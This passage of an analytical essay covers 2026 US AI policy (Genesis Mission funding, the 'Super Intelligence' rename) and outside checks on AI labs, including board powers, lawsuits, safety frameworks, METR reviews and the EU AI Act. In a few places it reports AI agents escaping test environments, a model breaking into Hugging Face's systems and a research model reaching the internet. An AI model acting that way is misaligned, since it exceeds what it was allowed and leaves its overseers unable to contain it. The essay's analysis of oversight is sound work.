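| Senate draft for Genesis work, 2027 | About $468 million | Congress had not yet decided |

The rows overlap, so the figures can't be added up. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives the figures for agencies, industry and Congress, and those for the platform and the first call come from IFP. LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that a president can't create funding by executive order. The programme has therefore depended largely on existing budgets.

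CSIS predicted that this would hurt some groups, including research programmes that gave up money for the platform and scientists who lost time on supercomputers. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced the $5 billion. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. When lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up, he said he was not aware of the details.

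In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, the energy official who runs the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Both sides could be partly right. If the department gives a fusion project the Genesis label and would have funded it anyway, other scientists lose nothing. If it funds a new AI project from a fixed budget, it has to cut something else. Settling the dispute would require comparing what each field received before and after the launch, not just the total, and separating new projects from relabelled ones.

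### How the first 297 projects got through

In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects, of which universities led 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The largest was a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). In October it added 12 large projects worth $159 million and six small ones. These include a simulation of an experimental fusion machine and software to design enzymes. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the first year's total as 297, one more than the two announcements' combined count.

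The call for proposals, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), lists the criteria in order of importance:

1. scientific or technical merit and impact
2. approach, methods and feasibility
3. the team, its resources and its management
4. commercial potential, for applied projects only
5. budget and value for money

Reviewers of basic research ask how well a project achieves "AI advantage" when they judge its merit. A team that could answer the same question more cheaply without AI would score badly on this criterion, however good its science.

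The call includes a stage gate. Small projects receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and after six months the department reviews whether AI has given them an advantage. Teams can show this by, for example, measuring how much faster they make discoveries. Only a small fraction will go on to a three-year award. This is a stricter test than Japan's planners or DARPA set for themselves. Its main weaknesses are that teams may propose their own measures of success and that the department judging them wants the programme to grow. Most of the first reviews were not due until around the turn of 2027.

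The five criteria do not include ethics. Reviewers of applied projects ask whether the work considers safety and environmental impact over the life of the technology, and reviewers of every project ask whether the team has identified risks and planned for them. The second question is part of feasibility, where a "risk" may simply be that the experiment fails. In April the Department of Energy added a few more questions for reviewers of large applied projects, according to its *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026). Teams must also obey export controls, and the award conditions cover screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a pathogen.

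The department reviews projects for the risk of foreign government influence, separately from scientific merit, and can refuse funding because of it. Applicants can't appeal. Officials therefore know how to build a risk review with the power to refuse, but they have used it to protect American research from rivals and have no equivalent for protecting the public from the research. CSIS gave one reason to want such a review when it warned that models trained on sensitive federal data could reveal information with military uses. It found no framework in Trump's order for managing this risk.

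The European Union's closest counterpart does include an ethics review. In October 2025 the European Commission announced RAISE, a pilot that pools computing power, data and researchers for AI in science. It planned to spend €600 million from Horizon Europe, the Union's research programme, on access to computing, and to double the programme's annual investment in AI to more than €3 billion. The Commission also cited Europe's competitive position, so its reasons were similar to the American ones. But applicants to Horizon Europe must complete an ethics self-assessment, and the programme's regulation requires the Commission to reject or end ethically unacceptable projects. Like most of the reviews since 1990, this one gives officials power over how researchers work but little occasion to ask whether AI was the best use of the money.

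### "Super Intelligence" by order

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House said the new name better captures the promise of today's systems, which "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the idea to a speech at the United Nations the week before, in which Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, with no option to keep the old name. "Super" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

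The order left the law unchanged and defines Super Intelligence as whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the old statutory wording as the definition, so it is unclear whether he had met the deadline.

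Giella's *Newsweek* article describes agencies that mostly comply but use both names. The State Department calls one programme a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but writes "AI" four times further down the page. Half of the 12 large Genesis projects announced in October have "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old name. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near real superintelligence.

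Tewari (2026), in *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb*, objects that "artificial intelligence" is the established name of a scientific field with seventy years of journals and conferences. That name was also partly marketing, since John McCarthy wanted to set his work apart from the existing field of cybernetics. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, thinks people already pay too much attention to the intelligence and too little to the artifice.

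The renaming is an unusually clean test of whether a grander name changes how people treat a technology. The name changed on a known date while the machines and the statute stayed the same, and California, which kept the old name, provides a comparison. So far the visible effects are on paperwork. In July the Department of Energy described its projects as "AI-enabled", and in October it described the new ones as work on SI, but those teams had applied by May under the old name. Nor did the new name obviously make Congress more willing to spend. The Senate's November draft offered far less than the White House had asked for, although the House had signalled its reluctance months earlier.

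A better test would ask two random groups whether they support the same safety rule, using the term "AI" for one group and "Super Intelligence" for the other. Support could rise or fall, because the grander name might make people more afraid of the technology or prouder of it. Trump said that it "might be too super", and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

The new name will predictably cause confusion. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition on superintelligence, and in December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban. Under the federal definition, a ban on Super Intelligence would cover spam filters. An official could also truthfully report that the government had used Super Intelligence safely for years, but that report would not be about the machines that worry Sanders.

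### Does talk of a race weaken support for safety?

Researchers have better evidence about the word "race". In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One randomly chosen group read only that, while each of the other groups also read an argument that the United States should stay ahead, that an arms race was dangerous, or that people in both countries share a common humanity.

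All four groups then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if the United States gave up some advantages. The argument for staying ahead made little difference. The warning about the dangers reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Ratings of the two policies were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so many people saw no conflict between competing and cooperating.

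This suggests that talk of a race doesn't by itself turn the public against safety measures, and that people respond when someone explains the danger. But the comparison group had also read about a race, so the experiment can't show what happens when nobody mentions one. It also predates ChatGPT by four years. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American leadership in technology, found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. The survey didn't vary its wording, so it can't show how talk of a race affects opinion either.

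Describing AI development as a race may matter more to officials than to voters, as it seems to have done when Congress funded Strategic Computing. A survey of the public would not measure its effect on officials.

### The four checks

The commission gave a specific reason for an AGI programme, to reach AGI before China, but did not explain what Americans would do with it afterwards. The Genesis Mission has a vague headline promise, though its best challenges are very specific.

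Evidence that China was not racing could have disproved the commission's reason, but its proposal set no point for checking. The department can miss its nuclear targets, and individual Genesis teams can fail at six months, but no one can tell whether the programme as a whole has doubled scientific productivity until someone decides how to measure it.

Neither proposal began with a comparison of alternatives, and the government chose AI before finding out why research has become less productive. CSIS observes that nobody is sure of the reason. The easy discoveries may be gone, researchers may be less able, or the boundaries between disciplines may keep them on narrow problems. AI might help if the easy discoveries are gone, but a funder could address the boundaries between disciplines by changing who is eligible for grants.

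Congress used some of its power to refuse funding when it rejected the $1.2 billion request. IFP had urged lawmakers to demand concrete goals and a clear spending plan before approving more money, which would have made the budget process a review of purpose as well as cost. Independent reviewers may also lose more of their power to choose individual projects, because the White House has proposed letting political appointees decide which research grants the government funds. Thousands of scientists have objected to the proposal, but they can only advise the government.

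## The labs under outside review, 2023–2026

Congress can refuse to fund a government AI programme, but the leading AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers. People who wanted to check or stop these companies have therefore had to find other ways. Since 2023 they have kept a charity in control of OpenAI and taken several companies to court, and Europe's regulators have gained the power to take a model off the market. By early December 2026 nobody had forced a company to stop pursuing AGI.

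| Who reviews | What they may examine | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board | Anything the company does | Any model, and the chief executive's employment |
| State attorneys general | Whether a charity's assets serve its stated purpose | A restructuring, by going to court |
| Judges | The claims that someone with a right to sue brings | Whatever an injunction forbids |
| Executives, under a safety framework | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Their own company's training and releases |
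| Outside evaluators | What the company shows them | Nothing |
| The European Commission | Models on the European market | Sales in Europe |
| Employees | What they see at work | Nothing formally, but they can leave |

A lab's safety framework provides outside review only if someone outside the company checks how its executives apply it.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him. The founders had designed the company so that the board could do this without the investors' consent.

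Within days more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff, and they would have built the same systems at Microsoft without a charity overseeing them. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, reportedly told executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. The Charter supports her view, since it allows OpenAI to fulfil its mission without building AGI itself. But the directors had barely explained their decision to the staff, and Altman was back within a week. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

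A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. So nobody knows how the staff would have responded if the board had stopped a dangerous model and published its reasons. But the staff did show that a board's legal power has little effect if employees would rather follow the chief executive.

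OpenAI later gave a narrower power to a smaller group of directors, the Safety and Security Committee, which from 2024 could delay a launch over safety concerns, Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may ask for an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so for the August 2026 edition, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

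### Two attorneys general and a charity

OpenAI is meant to benefit humanity, but the public can't easily sue if it fails to do so. American states deal with this problem by having their attorneys general supervise charities. An attorney general may examine whether a charity is using its assets for its stated purpose, and can ask a court to block a transaction that would divert assets from that purpose.

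In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI also credited discussions with civic leaders, and Musk was suing it at the time, so the attorneys general may not have been the only cause. Even so, this is the clearest case in these years of outsiders changing a major decision at an AI lab.

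The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the rest of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, in return for a rule that puts the mission first in safety decisions and a foundation committee that can halt a release. They can check fairly easily that the committee exists and receives the information it needs, but they would need their own technical staff to find out whether it had approved a model it should have stopped.

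### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk had tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose himself. He put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He wanted both men dismissed and the for-profit company dismantled. Ruwitch (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to pay as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's foundation.

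On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had made his last contribution four years before he sued. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the jurors had to settle the time limit first, so they never considered whether the founders had broken their promises. Semafor noted that the verdict cleared the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public.

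If Musk had won, the court would have compared what OpenAI's founders did with what they had promised, but would have had no reason to ask whether the promise was a good one. The money would have gone to a charity whose stated purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and the charity could have spent it on building AGI.

### A suit against building AGI

Four non-profit groups made a much more radical request on 12 November 2026, asking a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), list five practices that they call unlawful, including developing AGI or superintelligence and using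 AI systems to improve themselves. No defendant had responded by the day after the filing.

The plaintiffs face several obstacles. Under this law, a private party can normally sue only if it has lost money or property, and four advocacy groups will have to show that they did. A practice counts as "unlawful" only if it breaks some other law, and no California statute forbids building AGI. To grant the request, a judge would also have to define "new model" precisely enough for engineers to comply. Microsoft and the Chinese developers are not defendants, so they could continue developing models even if the request were granted.

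But the law also prohibits "unfair" practices. Californian courts have several tests for unfairness, and one of them weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. A judge who applied that test to AGI would have to hear evidence about what AGI is for. The companies would have to defend their general promises of benefit against an opponent, under rules of evidence.

In the complaint, the plaintiffs also attack the race argument, objecting that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". Their evidence includes warnings that the companies' executives have given about their own technology. This is a fair use of public statements, but unfortunately, executives who expect their warnings to be quoted in court have a reason to stop giving them, much as NeurIPS authors had a reason to play down dangers.

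### One threshold, from test to consequence

Safety frameworks usually work the same way at each company. The developer chooses some severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and describes how capable a model would have to be to create each one. It tests new models against these capability thresholds. If a model crosses one, the developer must have certain safeguards ready before going further.

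OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two main thresholds for each danger. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In 2026, Astra became the first model to reach the Critical threshold, for cyberattacks.

1. OpenAI set the threshold at a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.
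2. On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company announced that it had preliminary evidence that Astra might be such a model.
3. The framework committed OpenAI to pause development at that point so that it could work on safeguards. It had already paused some of its work for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) describes as its first pause over safety.
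4. After more tests, the company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and set out stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI then released the model. By 11 September customers were using it so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

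The framework therefore delayed a valuable product and changed the conditions of its release, which is more than most of the advisory bodies since 1990 achieved. It was unlikely to do more, because OpenAI's rules set requirements for dangerous capabilities but don't name any that the company will refuse to build.

OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. It was rewriting the framework during the same weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The 2025 edition allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so competition could justify changing a framework that was supposed to restrain it.

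### The second pause, and safety cases

In July, an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. OpenAI cited the break-in and the evidence about Astra when it announced the August pause, though it told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in.

The second pause followed another incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that a research model gained limited access to the internet, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. No threshold required the pause. OpenAI saw that its containment had failed and stopped until it had improved the containment, which suggests that executives will sometimes act without a rule when the failure is obvious.

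During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for "safety cases" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Airlines and nuclear power stations already depend on them. The change from thresholds to safety cases matters mainly because it reverses the burden of proof. The developer must stop training unless it can show that continuing is acceptable, instead of continuing unless a test finds something alarming.

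OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation. By November it required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. Earlier rules had focused on release, but a model can do damage long before then, as Hugging Face had experienced.

Anthropic moved in the other direction. Its original policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The third version dropped its unilateral promises to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints that includes this change, written by Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, and a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility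 and pointed to costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including strict filters on biology and a delay to a model called Mythos.

Those decisions are evidence of good intentions. But people outside the company wanted the old promise because they could not check those intentions, and a promise the company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome gives them little protection. In August Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, and its new policy does not require anyone else to agree with that judgement.

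### Agreements between rivals

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. By August 2026 all the leading developers had signed the joint letter "Pacing the Frontier", although Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were still going ahead. At an OpenAI staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a pause with rivals. Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach.

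Amodei made the more concrete proposal that month that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not the others followed. The idea is sensible because inspections could ease the trust dilemma between the companies, which is much the same as the one Katzke and Futerman described between the United States and China.

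Voluntary agreements still leave each company free to put its competitive position first. After the White House announced its SI Accords, a voluntary arrangement with the industry, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this can accept a slower race but not losing it, and if every signatory believes it, none will stop first.

OpenAI now wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before they passed each limit. As *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out, the company has not said where the limits should be or how a developer would pass the first check. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, which would bind developers that are reluctant to sign an agreement, at least within the United States.

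### What METR could see and say

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, is the best-known outside evaluator. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR published its assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

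Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The two findings are compatible, just as an inspector may believe that a bridge will hold because only cyclists use it and still reject the engineer's calculations. But METR's reason for reassurance weakens each time Anthropic trains a more capable model, whereas a sound method would have remained useful.

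This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, though readers can't know how often a company has used such a veto, because they see only published reviews.

METR's other reviews examined a different danger, that models might automate AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, after seeing much more of the company's private data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's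 early warning threshold.

This disagreement was about whether the company had reached a threshold it had set for itself, and METR could not make its own judgment binding. Anthropic can also change its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated ones for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons.

Better access for reviewers also brought more secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers move faster. That is a good reason if the worry is a race, but the removal also means the public has to trust METR's judgement of material that nobody else can examine.

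In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, its staff have close social ties to the labs, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't send its supervisors away.

The objection about authority is correct, because METR twice found a risk report's argument inadequate and could not make Anthropic fix it before using the models. The objection about independence is weaker, since an evaluator beholden to Anthropic probably wouldn't have published those findings. Gyges also suggests that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The evidence doesn't establish that it is one, but a government could reasonably worry that companies will present a friendly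 evaluator as a substitute for a regulator.

In November OpenAI brought in METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its own embedded assessors. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. They address several of Gyges's complaints about independence, but the assessors still can't stop a model.

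### Brussels and Sacramento

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers these incidents. If they are right, the Commission can remove a product from the European market but has little power over the experiments used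 to develop the next one.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties if they don't, but the state does not approve models.

These laws changed what companies write before any regulator had punished one. In May OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the new requirements. It covers released models but only some of the company's internal use. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its main set of rules, including internal practices that go further than the law. Anthropic wrote a similar "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin criticised for containing nothing binding about internal use. Companies have an incentive to keep their most demanding promises in the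 document that no regulator enforces.

### Leaving, and threatening to leave

Employees see problems earlier than any outsider, and a company can't easily replace its best researchers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

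The departures drew much public attention, but they are difficult to connect with a particular decision. Siddiqui lists resignations, viral warnings and disclosures about agents that had escaped their test environments among the events that preceded Altman's remarks about a joint pause. The research model that reached the internet was a more direct cause of the pause OpenAI actually made in September.

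An earlier departure is slightly more likely to have had an effect. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024 and publicly complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee. The company may have already planned the committee, but the complaint gave it a reason to announce it sooner.

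In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit at once, which gave them the power to bring back the chief executive. No comparable group has yet used such a threat to stop a model.

### Which of them can ask why

Most of these reviewers assume that somebody will build the system, and ask whether it is safe enough to train, use or sell. This is true of the safety frameworks, METR and most of the Commission's work on general-purpose models. Anthropic's August report has a section on the benefits of the company operating at the frontier, but these are again reasons for Anthropic to be the builder rather than reasons to build the system at all.

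Charity law goes further, because it concerns whom an organisation serves. If OpenAI built a perfectly safe AGI that made its investors rich but left most other people no better off, it would not violate any safety framework. An attorney general or the foundation's directors could still object, because the charity's purpose is to benefit all of humanity. This power covers only OpenAI, and the wording of the mission limits it. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, which assumes that AGI will be built, so a California official who concluded that OpenAI should not build it would have trouble showing that the attempt violated the charity's mission.

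The plaintiffs in the November 2026 lawsuit ask a court to forbid the building of advanced AI, mostly for safety reasons. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement by one of the four groups, mentions biological weapons and cyberattacks in its headline. Most of the case would fail if the companies could prove their models harmless, even if nobody wanted the models. Only the test that weighs harm against usefulness would require a judge to consider how people benefit from them.

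Legislators can settle some purpose questions directly. The AI Act bans a short list of uses, including most software that infers employees' emotions at work. A developer can't escape that ban by making the software more accurate, because Europe's lawmakers decided that employers should not have it. Stanford's panel, by contrast, had approved a project on detecting stress at work once the researchers promised to write about privacy. But the ban works because it targets a specific use. A general model has thousands of uses, and its developer can remove the forbidden ones and sell the rest.

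OpenAI borrowed the idea of a safety case from the nuclear industry. In Britain, the operator of a reactor must show that it is safe. Before anyone may introduce a new type of reactor, a minister must also decide whether its benefits outweigh the harm it may do to health. Ministers made that decision for two designs in 2010. Officials can make this judgement because they know a reactor is for producing electricity. To judge a general AI model in the same way, they would first need its developer to tell them what it is for.
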